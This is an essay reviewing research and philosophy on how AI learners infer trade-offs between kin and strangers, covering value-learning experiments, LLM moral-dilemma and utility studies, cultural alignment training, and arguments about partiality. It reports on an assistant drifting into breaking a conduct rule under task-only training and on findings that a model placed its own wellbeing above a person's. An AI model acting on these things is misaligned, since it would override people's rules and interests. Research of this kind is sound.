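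The proof assumes that people know what their companions want and respond to one another according to a choice rule much like the one in the 2017 model. It also assumes that each person's λ is the same towards everyone. But if Ben is Anna's brother and Cara is a stranger, whether Anna gives them equal weight is what we are trying to learn. She might get a private reward of 1 from tidying, give Ben's gains a weight of 0.4 and not care about Cara. Tidying would still be worth 1 + 4 = 5 to her with Ben and 1 with Cara, so her behaviour would look the same as before.

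More varied observations could separate the two explanations. On a day when Ben would gain only 4 from a tidy kitchen, tidying would be worth 2 to Anna if she valued everyone at 0.5, but 2.6 if she favoured her brother. To infer a weight on kin, a learner would need this kind of variation for relatives and strangers separately, or several relatives who gained different amounts. The theorem does not establish how much variation would be enough.

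Villin and Dimitrakakis also drop the assumption about the choice rule in their main practical method, which requires only that people act nearly as well as they could. In randomly generated three-player games, the method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when it observed four different groups and 0.352 when it observed only one, with the same total amount of data, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another of their methods did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), so a second group is not always essential. However, they found inference from a single group extremely difficult in four-player games.

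In a second experiment, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver the food, and one wanted both. Their altruism levels were all between −0.25 and 0, so at best they were indifferent to each other. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted, then built an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. A partner based on observations of all three pairs helped a chef almost as well as one that knew his true rewards, even though nobody in those observations had behaved altruistically.

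A rival method, which observed one pair, produced partners that tried to give the chef something he did not want. Raising their intended altruism therefore did not make him better off, and sometimes made him worse off. A machine that gives a lot of weight to other people can still harm them if it misjudges what is good for them.

These chefs and players were all simulated and followed the choice rule from the proof, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work on people. Real colleagues often do not know what the others want and change their behaviour as they find out, which the model does not allow for.

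### Whether learned trade-offs last

A machine that has learned a trade-off correctly may lose it if it keeps learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this in a mathematical model. The trade-off in the model is between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, not between oneself and one's kin, and the model has no term for anybody's welfare. One example is an assistant that receives an urgent request to share a sensitive document. In each kind of situation, people reward sharing some fraction of the time and withholding the rest of the time. Copies of the assistant that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

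One way to settle such conflicts is to put fixed weights on the task and on conduct, much as the 2017 model puts weights on its principles. The example of Nagel's driver showed the weakness of this approach. If the task has any weight, a valuable enough task makes the assistant break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never reward it for doing so.

The alternative that Brennan and colleagues favour is to count. For each situation, the assistant keeps a record of what people rewarded:

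probability of doing the task = (1 + times the task was rewarded) / (2 + times the situation arose)

The 1 and the 2 in the formula represent an even-handed starting guess. If people have rewarded good conduct on all of 100 occasions, the probability of breaking the rule is 1/102, or about 1%. The formula does not include the value of the task, so a more tempting task does not change this probability. With enough experience, the assistant's behaviour matches how often people reward each action.

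But counting separately for each situation is a form of memorising cases. In a situation it has never met, the assistant uses its starting guess of 50%. In a numerical example with 144 situations, the counting rule did better than the best fixed weights only after about nine experiences of each situation. The assistant can also use its experience of similar situations, but then something has to determine which situations are similar, just as a child has to learn who counts as kin.

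The researchers then consider what happens if developers take an assistant that has learned good conduct from people and train it further in a test environment that rewards only finishing the task. They calculated how many of these later experiences it would take before the assistant broke the rule at least half of the time, and before a first violation became more likely than not:

| Occasions on which people rewarded good conduct | Task-only experiences until it breaks the rule half the time | Task-only experiences until a first violation is likely |
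|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Violations start long before the assistant's learning is undone. Undoing that learning takes as many experiences as acquiring it did, but each task-only experience slightly raises the probability of a violation, and the risks add up. A hundred times as much good experience postpones the first violation only about ninefold. Running many copies at once makes it come sooner. By the same formula, after 1,000 good experiences, a first violation becomes likely after 37 task-only experiences with one copy and after 4 with 100 copies.

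A learner that forgets old experiences loses most of this protection. Brennan and colleagues also describe a learner that moves a tenth of the way each time towards whatever people rewarded most recently. However long people have trained it, seven task-only experiences make it break the rule at least half of the time. It continues to behave well only if it keeps returning to people who reward good conduct. But it adapts faster when people's standards change than a learner that counts all experiences equally, which keeps giving full weight to past standards.

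All of this follows from the counting rule, and real machines may not learn that way. In experiments with small neural networks, the researchers found that the training target and memory also mattered, but they say these experiments do not establish that the same mechanisms govern language models.

The arithmetic would be the same for a program that counted how often people put a relative before a stranger. Suppose it observed families doing so 100 times and then observed a government office where officials always chose the better candidate. If it kept one count for both places, it would favour relatives less and less, until after 100 observations in the office it favoured them only half the time, even at home. Keeping separate counts for home and office would prevent this, but the program would first have to recognise that an official's duties differ from a brother's.

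## Trade-offs in language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Its developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The text comes from many societies, so it includes the views of relatives who expect an official to hire his brother and of journalists who want him jailed for it. To predict both kinds of text well, the model has to learn how much weight each group gives to family, but it doesn't have to adopt either view, just as the foreign auditor can predict a ministry's appointments without approving of them. A model may therefore predict that people will do one thing, rate another as right, and choose a third when it makes the decision itself. Researchers have tested all three, but the evidence on kin and strangers is limited.

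### Reporting a relative or a stranger

The closest test comes from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which used stories in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The frauds ranged from adding $20 to a travel expense to adding $20,000 to a department's budget. Each story ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. The researchers gave 432 prompts for each question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1.

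All six models predicted that people would report a crime less often if the culprit was close to the witness. On average, they predicted that people would report about half of the crimes. But when asked what was right, the models chose reporting more than 90% of the time, and they chose it about as often when asked what they would do themselves. When the culprit was a best friend who had broken into a home and taken the valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people would not do it.

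The models seem able to predict loyalty but give it little weight in their own decisions. Another possible explanation is the wording. The culprit was always the witness's relative ("their sibling"), so a model asked what "you" would do could answer as an outsider with no tie to him. Even a model that gave kin a high weight might then report somebody else's brother. The question about what is right has a different problem, because a model can judge it right to report a brother but also permissible to stay silent. A duty to the law may also determine the answer however much the witness values the culprit, as in the story about the friend who hit a pedestrian.

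Only four annotators took part in the human comparison, which covered 80 of the cases. They judged whether the crimes should be reported, while the models predicted whether people would report them. The two rankings of the cases agreed closely, but both probably reflect how serious the crimes were. The study therefore can't establish whether people really report their relatives as rarely as the models predicted.

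The researchers suggest that the training models receive after first learning from text may make their answers reflect how people should behave rather than how they do. They explored this by testing four versions of an open model called OLMo. One version called reporting right in 99% of cases, chose it in 99% and predicted it in 78%. Another called it right in 84%, chose it in 53% and predicted it in 11%, so a model's own decisions do not always follow what it calls right. But all four versions had already gone through the later training, and we cannot tell what it changed without an earlier version to compare.

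### Dividing money with an anonymous player

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model played the dictator game and gave the other player 46.4% of the money on average. When prompted to be generous, it gave 49.1%. By the formula used earlier for people's gifts, giving 46.4% means counting the other player 0.87 times as much as oneself. The 46.4% average is close to the highest that Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues found in any of their populations.

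Unlike a person, though, a model that gives half the money away loses nothing it could have spent. As with people who split a windfall equally, its gift may reflect a rule about fair division more than the weight it gives to others' interests. The other player also had no stated relationship to the model, so the gift doesn't show how the model would treat a brother.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out what happens inside the model. They compared its internal activity under generous and selfish instructions, looked for features associated with altruistic choices, and tested whether those features influenced what it gave. Someone could use the same method to test whether a model's generosity to a brother depends on different features than its generosity to a stranger.

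People may also expect more generosity from a model than from a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,658 participants rated the appropriateness of choices in dictator and ultimatum games. They disapproved more of low offers when a language model made them on somebody's behalf. They also found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a model had made it. So a model that copied people's own offers exactly could still fall short of their expectations.

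### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' values on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. The order matters because an indifferent model may pick "A" every time, and averaging over both orders turns this into an even split.

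The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and chose the values that best fitted the answers:

probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 84% of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones.

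To get exchange rates, the researchers asked about different numbers of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The utility of N lives in a country is *a* ln N + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants for that country. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, but *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e²·³, or about 10, American lives. The researchers found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. They also reported that its choices traded about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

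These ratios are very sensitive to small changes in utility. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the gap in *b* divided by *a*:

| Gap in *b* | Exchange rate if *a* = 1 | Exchange rate if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 99 |

A model can therefore rank most outcomes in the same order on two occasions and still produce very different exchange rates. The logarithmic curve also differs from the formula in the 2017 model, which adds up benefits to different people. On the curve, saving two lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000.

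The question is also ambiguous. The prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world and does not make clear that the people in the rejected option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more welcome one. A critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with the original wording and got an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. When each option also stated who would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared.

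The evidence of selfishness is also uncertain. Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing in years of healthy life, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program. In a smaller test by the same critic, GPT-4o-mini's choices gave more value to extra years for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may have been answering as if "you" were a person. If so, its answers don't measure how much weight it gives to its own wellbeing.

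### The same choice in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same when they changed the phrasing, added typing errors or placed the question after a long passage about software. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. Their models chose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The models could reason before answering. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-MoE, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

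Across 50 outcomes, the models kept different kinds of outcome in broadly the same order, but exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size could reverse a recommendation. For example, a model with no particular task might count a brother's welfare twice as much as a stranger's. In the hiring case it would recommend the brother, because 2 is above the threshold of 1.5. Dividing that weight by 2.47 gives 0.81, so the model would then recommend the stranger. Trhlik and colleagues compared outcomes such as lives in different regions, not the welfare of brothers and strangers, so weights on kin may shift by a different amount.

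They also looked for favouritism between countries. Each model answered 126,000 questions about which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or more beautiful people. On subjective questions, Mistral Small 4 (French), Qwen3-30B-MoE (Chinese) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (American) all leaned towards countries in the Global South. They should have leaned in different directions if they favoured their developers' countries as people favour their own group, so this is some evidence against a simple national in-group. However, finding a country attractive is not the same as giving its people's welfare more weight.

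All five models moved further towards the Global South when writing a video script. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that models have a family of stances that depend on context, rather than one fixed set of preferences. But a model writing a video script has to speak as the person who will deliver it. Its choice may partly be a prediction of what such a person would say, so the change need not mean that its own preferences changed. People's trade-offs also vary with their role, as in the story of the professor and her two students.

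### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model's answers to paired questions may not predict what it does in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between the two. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But they also note that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country when asked directly, even though its paired choices imply that it does.

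*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well models perform. If a model's preferences motivate it as a person's do, it should produce better work when an outcome it prefers is at stake. The paper found no such effect, however large the difference in utility between the two outcomes. The models could have done better, since another prompt easily improved their work. Both results can be right, because naming a painting is still a way of stating a preference.

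The gap matters for trade-offs between people because the models in all these experiments mostly answer questions. A model that picks job candidates or decides whose message to answer first would be acting on a trade-off. How it treats a user's brother in that situation could differ from what it calls right, what it predicts people would do, and what it says it would do itself.

### Different languages and countries

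If models had learned each society's moral trade-offs along with its language, they should answer the same question differently in Arabic and in English. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were strongly correlated across all of them. However, the outcomes in these questions differed so much in importance that people from any two societies would probably also rank most of them the same way. For example, nearly everyone prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact. The high correlations could therefore hide large differences between languages in how much a model favours family.

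Researchers have also given models moral dilemmas in different languages, but these dilemmas do not isolate how much weight the models give to kin. Jin and colleagues (2025) extended tests based on the Moral Machine, where all the characters are strangers, to several languages, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* notes. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) uses stories in which loyalty to a friend conflicts with honesty, such as one about a colleague whose serious error nobody has noticed. As with Trompenaars's accident story, answers could differ between languages for reasons other than the weight given to a friend.

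There is more evidence on whether models can match a country's survey answers when told whom to imitate. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, gave seven small models 44 questions on social values from the World Values Survey, which polls representative samples of people in many countries. The models had to answer as the people described in profiles of 1,000 real respondents from each of five countries. The researchers compared the distribution of the models' answers with the survey's, using a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two are identical.

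Llama 3.1 8B had an average mismatch of 0.60 before extra training. It matched Mexican answers best (0.54) and German answers worst (0.67), which does not fit the common view that models are closest to rich Western countries by default. The comparison between countries is rough, because the measure also depends on how divided each country's respondents are. In six of the seven models, a prompt that named only the culture gave a worse match than the individual profiles. That is plausible if, as in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people differ much more within countries than between them.

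These answers are predictions of what particular people would say. A model could get every prediction right and still apply the same trade-offs when advising users in all five countries.

### Training in a society's values

Liu and colleagues then tried to teach the models values through examples of social life instead of statements about values. They had two copies of a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, act out conversations in settings adapted to each culture, so that a scene in a London bar might move to a teahouse in Suzhou. A model also wrote down the intention behind each remark and whether it reflected a cultural expectation. In one case, it wrote that a speaker was being humble because the other person was older or of higher status. The smaller models learned to continue the conversations and identify the intentions.

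This is closer to the 2017 model than most training methods are, because the learner has to infer people's goals from their behaviour. But the larger model played every part in the conversations, with no real members of the society involved, so models trained on them could learn only its portrayal of how people behave in Suzhou. If that portrayal exaggerated how much people favour relatives, the trained models would learn the exaggeration too.

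The training helped some models much more than others. The average mismatch with the survey fell from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.608 to 0.603 for Mistral 7B, and it rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B. The test again used the 44 survey questions and the respondents' profiles. It measured general social values, not how the trained models would divide something between a relative and a stranger.

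In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) based a language model's training rewards on the World Values Survey. They selected 62 questions on which countries disagreed, covering themes such as gender roles, family obligations and what is morally permissible. For each of nine countries, they turned the most common answer to each question into a statement of the local norm. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct then answered other questions, and GPT-4o-mini gave it a reward of 1 if its answer supported a relevant norm, −1 if it contradicted one, and 0 if it did neither.

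A single model trained on all nine countries improved its average match with survey answers from 72 to 83 out of 100, compared with 79 for ordinary training on example answers. Some of this gain may come from overlap between the training and the test, since the norms came from the same survey. But the model probably learned more than the answers to particular questions. On a separate questionnaire about national culture, its average distance from the published country scores fell from 246 to 118, and it generally got better at recognising offensive or hateful text in different languages.

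However, the method treats the most common answer as the norm for everyone. If 55% of people in a country agree with a statement and 45% disagree, the model loses reward whenever it gives the minority answer. The hierarchical learner in the 2017 model would instead learn the average and allow for individuals to differ from it. Agreement with a norm also does not determine how much weight a person gives to family, group members or strangers, and none of the three main tests required the model to choose between people with different relationships to someone, such as a relative and a stranger.

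Mazeika and colleagues tried a third source of values, a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct voted as six Americans whose profiles were drawn from census data, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This is good evidence that training can change a model's choices between outcomes it has not seen compared. Because the voters were simulated, the test could not show whether the trained model had moved closer to real Americans. It also covered outcomes in general rather than trade-offs between family and strangers.

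## Whether a learner should adopt its society's trade-offs

Even if a learner matches its society's trade-offs perfectly, those trade-offs may be wrong. Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question of partiality, which means giving some people more weight because of their relationship to oneself.

### The case against strong partiality

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. He argued that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even though it will muddy his clothes. A Bengali 10,000 miles away has the same claim to his help as a neighbour's child ten yards away, as long as he can help both equally well. The number of other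 people who could help also makes no difference, since he would still have to save the child if others at the pond were doing nothing.

A weaker version of the principle requires people to prevent only very bad things, and only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Singer thinks even this version makes it wrong to buy clothes just to look well dressed when the money could keep someone from starving. Most people regard giving the money away as charity, which is good but not required.

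The weaker version of Singer's principle does not require equal weights. The woman in the worked example gives her own welfare a weight of 0.4 and an out-group stranger's a weight of 0.03. If ruined clothes would lower her welfare by 1 and drowning would lower the child's by 10,000, she compares a weighted loss of 0.4 with one of 300 and wades in. By the same weights, she should send the price of new clothes to Bengal. If she saves the child but sends nothing, no single weight on strangers fits both choices. A learner might account for this by adding distance to its list of principles, but Singer would say she has made a mistake.

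Singer answers the objection that people don't judge as he does by saying that he was not describing how they judge. He accepts that societies may draw the line between duty and charity where they do because they need rules against killing and stealing more than they need their members to help outsiders, but this would explain the line without justifying it.

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argues against limiting equal concern to one's own group. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" will not persuade the others. They need reasons that treat their own interests as no more important than other members'. This allows special duties to kin, because everyone may do as much for their own kin as others do for theirs. But the same demand for reasons applies to the group, and "it is my society" is no better an answer than "it benefits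 me". Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people step onto without knowing how far it will take them. In 1790, for example, France stopped confiscating the property of foreigners who died. Napoleon's code later limited this protection to foreigners whose own countries did the same for the French, but the limit lasted only until 1819.

A defender of partiality can agree that no society matters more than another and still hold that the members of each may favour their own, as parents do. The argument about justification does not rule this out, but a test in Singer's *Outsiders* (2004) might. For each kind of partiality, Singer asks whether accepting it is best when everyone's interests count equally. Parental love passes because it is hard to suppress. Even in the more radical Israeli kibbutzim, which raised children communally and frowned on special affection for one's own child,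 mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold theirs. Friendship passes because few people can live well without it, and gratitude because it encourages cooperation. Racial preference fails because it has contributed to terrible crimes and people have shown that they can give it up.

Partiality that passes the test is justified only as far as it is needed to secure these benefits. Parents should meet their children's needs and make them feel loved, but they need not satisfy every wish. Applied to the 2017 model, the test would keep the principles of kin and direct reciprocity but limit their weights. A learner cannot find those limits by observing how much its neighbours favour their children.

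### Relationships as sources of reasons

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that defences of this kind misunderstand love. He considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that her being his wife should be reason enough to save her, and that if the man also acts on the thought that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

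Singer answers with a two-level theory that he takes from R. M. Hare. In everyday life, people should act on good dispositions without calculating. They should look for impartial reasons only when they step back and ask which dispositions to keep. A man visiting a sick friend does not need an impartial reason to go. But if nobody ever looked for such reasons, people could not tell which loyalties to trust, and some people have found loyalty to race as natural as loyalty to family.

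This explains why the husband need not calculate, but it still makes his wife's claim on him depend on the general benefits of marriage. Samuel Scheffler has argued that the relationship itself gives people reasons to act. Valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as reasons to act that one would not otherwise have. A man who cares no more about his friend's troubles than about anyone else's does not really value the friendship.

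Scheffler also takes seriously an objection on behalf of people outside the relationship. Friends already benefit from friendship, and if they also put each other first, people with fewer or poorer friends lose twice. In the hiring case, the stranger loses the job because they have no brother in the ministry. Scheffler argues well that a brother's needs count specially for the official, but the argument does not determine how much.

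### Parfit's argument that common-sense morality defeats itself

Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, asked whether people who do what their morality tells them could achieve its aims less well as a result. The full argument is in Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*. In one of its cases, two parents cannot communicate, and each can either benefit their own child or benefit the other's child somewhat more. The book only ranks the outcomes, but numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose Maria and Tom can each give their own child 5 or the other's child 8:

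| | Tom helps his own child | Tom helps Maria's child |
|---|---|---|
| Maria helps her own child | Each child gets 5 | Maria's gets 13, Tom's gets 0 |
| Maria helps Tom's child | Maria's gets 0, Tom's gets 13 | Each child gets 8 |

Whatever Tom does, Maria's child gets 5 more if Maria helps her own child, and the same is true for Tom and his child. If both parents follow common-sense morality and help their own child, each child gets 5, but if they help each other's child, each gets 8. By following common-sense morality, the parents therefore do worse at achieving its aim for them, that their own child should do well. The argument does not assume that Maria should care about Tom's child as much as her own.

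Whether the children lose out depends on how partial their parents are. A parent who counts her own child *w* times as much as the other's will give her own child 5 rather than give the other child 8 if 5*w* is more than 8, which means *w* is above 1.6. At a weight of 1.2, both parents help the other's child and neither child loses out. At a weight of 10, Maria would rather give her own child 5 than give Tom's child 49, and if Tom had the same choice and the same weight, each child would lose 44. Stronger partiality makes such losses more common and larger.

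Cases with only two parents are rare, but Parfit thinks that cases with many people are very common. On an overfished lake, each fisherman can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, but if all the fishermen do so, all their children go hungry. Suppose each of 100 parents can either give their own child 5 units of benefit or contribute to something that gives every child 0.08 units, or 8 in total. Each child gets 8 units if every parent contributes, but only 5 if none do.

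Under Parfit's revision, everyone should ideally stop giving priority to their own when partiality defeats itself in this way. In practice some people will not, so each person should stop if he believes that enough others will. "Enough" is the smallest number at which the contributors' children are better off than if nobody had contributed. Here it is 63, because 63 × 0.08 = 5.04. Parfit thinks parents need a moral rule because love alone will not get them to contribute, since a parent who keeps his 5 while 63 others contribute has a child with 10.04.

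Self-interest has the same problem, but Parfit thinks the problem does not refute it, only because self-interest is a theory of what is rational for one person. On most views, morality answers the question of how everyone should act, so it ought to succeed when everyone follows it. He adds that if Maria and Tom could talk, then under common-sense morality itself, each should promise to help the other's child, on condition that the other promised the same.

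In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) rejects the claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. Partial duties can be defended as rules rather than targets. If looking after one's own child is a duty like keeping promises, then Maria and Tom have both done their duty, however little their children got. Parfit answers that moral duties are not pointless tests of obedience, and that we should care for a child partly because it matters how she fares. A defender could add that some benefits have to come from a particular person, as when a father reads to his daughter. Parfit allows for this, but points out that each parent might still be able to help the other give more of these benefits.

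Parfit does accept one important limit. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children survive instead of six. Parfit still thinks it better on the whole that parents love their children so much that they may be unable to choose otherwise. He thinks governments, however, should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when this would be better for all their citizens.

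The argument is convincing where every family has something to gain from the others' restraint, but it is much weaker when applied to people who have nothing to offer in return. A donor's own children will probably be no better off if all donors give to refugees, so the donors' partiality does not defeat itself. Parfit recognises this kind of gap and does not claim to have shown that everyone should count equally. His revision also makes a parent's duty depend on what others are doing, which a learner can observe. But if the learner copies the weights of villagers who contribute nothing, it will not contribute either.

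### What disagreement and consensus show

It is doubtful that differences between societies show that no weight on a brother is right for everyone, and also doubtful that, if none is, an official should use his own society's weight. Societies have also disagreed about what causes disease, and some were wrong. Singer draws nearly the opposite lesson from moral diversity to the relativist's. Special duties to one's own race once seemed obvious to many people and do not seem obvious to ethicists now, so the strength of an intuition is not a sufficient reason to accept it, whether it concerns race or fellow citizens.

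A relativist can answer that medicine has ways of settling its disputes, while moral philosophers seem no closer to consensus after several thousand years, as Sampson observes in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. That makes the first step more plausible but does not help with the second, because "Everyone should follow their own society" is itself a rule for everyone, and people disagree about it too.

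If disagreement counts against a universal answer, agreement should count in favour of one. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), argue that consensus can be evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone, and report experiments in which people treated it as evidence of this. A simplified calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of finding the right answer if there is one, and chooses between two answers at random if there isn't. A nine-to-one split among ten people is then about 14 times as likely if there is a right answer as if there isn't, while a six-to-four split is about four times as likely if there isn't.

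Family came first in nearly every country in the global survey, so by this reasoning the survey is better evidence that family should come first than that any particular weight is correct. But the calculation assumes that people judged independently. If nine of the ten copied the tenth, their agreement is no more evidence than one opinion. *Simulating Metaethics* (Becklloyd and Sytsma, 2019) examines this assumption in its criticism of the argument from consensus. External alignment violates the assumption, since people adopt the weights of those they value. Natural selection could also have led people everywhere to favour kin, whether or not they should.

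People's judgments about whether a moral claim is universal may depend on more than evidence. Moss (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, argues that these judgments also signal whether a person tolerates disagreement. In the simulations in *The meta-wisdom of crowds* (2021), populations inclined to treat moral claims as universal coordinated faster and earned more in total, but entrenched inequalities and eliminated diversity.

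### What "culturally appropriate" could mean

Oliveira and colleagues, who trained programs on people's sharing in a cooking game, have a good reason for wanting machines to learn values by observation. What is acceptable in one culture may be unacceptable in another, so a universal code would be hard to write. They think today's language models already apply one set of values to everybody. They propose that a machine could instead learn the values of the people around it, as a child does, and keep adjusting as those values change.

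Their programs learned each group's average behaviour. But "culturally appropriate" could also mean what people in the group say is right, or what they would think right after hearing the arguments. For example, most officials in a ministry might hire their relatives but say in a survey that this is wrong. After debate, they might decide that it is acceptable to hire a relative as a temporary clerk but not as a judge. A machine advising them could follow only one of these standards at a time.

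Even average behaviour may describe few people. In the cooking game, people within each group varied widely, with standard deviations at least twice the gap between the two groups' averages. Following the average can also mean going against the majority. If 60% of officials give a brother a weight of 1 and 40% give him 3, the average is 1.8. In the hiring case, a machine with that weight would choose the brother, although most of the officials would choose the stranger.

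Minorities and reformers belong to the culture as well. Singer quotes Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, which described a conflict between general values concerning all human beings and the narrower values of particular regions and classes. Myrdal thought that open discussion kept exposing the conflict, and that the general values were winning. A machine that learned from the average behaviour of white Southerners at the time would have learned to segregate, but it might have learned that segregation was wrong from the general principles that many Americans professed. Black Southerners were also part of Southern culture, and reformers could appeal to principles that their opponents already claimed to hold.

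A learner may also belong to groups that disagree. An official's family may expect him to hire his brother while his profession forbids it, and observing both groups more closely will not tell him which to follow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre wrote that people inherit obligations from their family, city, tribe and nation. Singer notes that the list omits race, and suspects that MacIntyre could not have included it without admitting that people must judge the obligations they inherit.

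Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could pick up prejudices from the people it watches, as children do. They suggest filtering both what it learns and what it does, to block behaviour that is discriminatory or violates the society's laws or principles. But somebody has to choose the filter's standard. Local law would have been no use in the segregated South, where it required discrimination. A standard from outside the society could work, but then the machine would not be learning its most important values by observation.

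A machine may also affect people it has not watched. If it advises the woman in the worked example on how to spend her evenings, it can reasonably use her weights. But if it learned only from her village and had to divide a river's water between that village and an out-group village downstream, it would count each person downstream a quarter as much as an unrelated villager (0.05 against 0.2). Even if all the villagers agree on that figure, their agreement gives the people downstream no reason to accept it.
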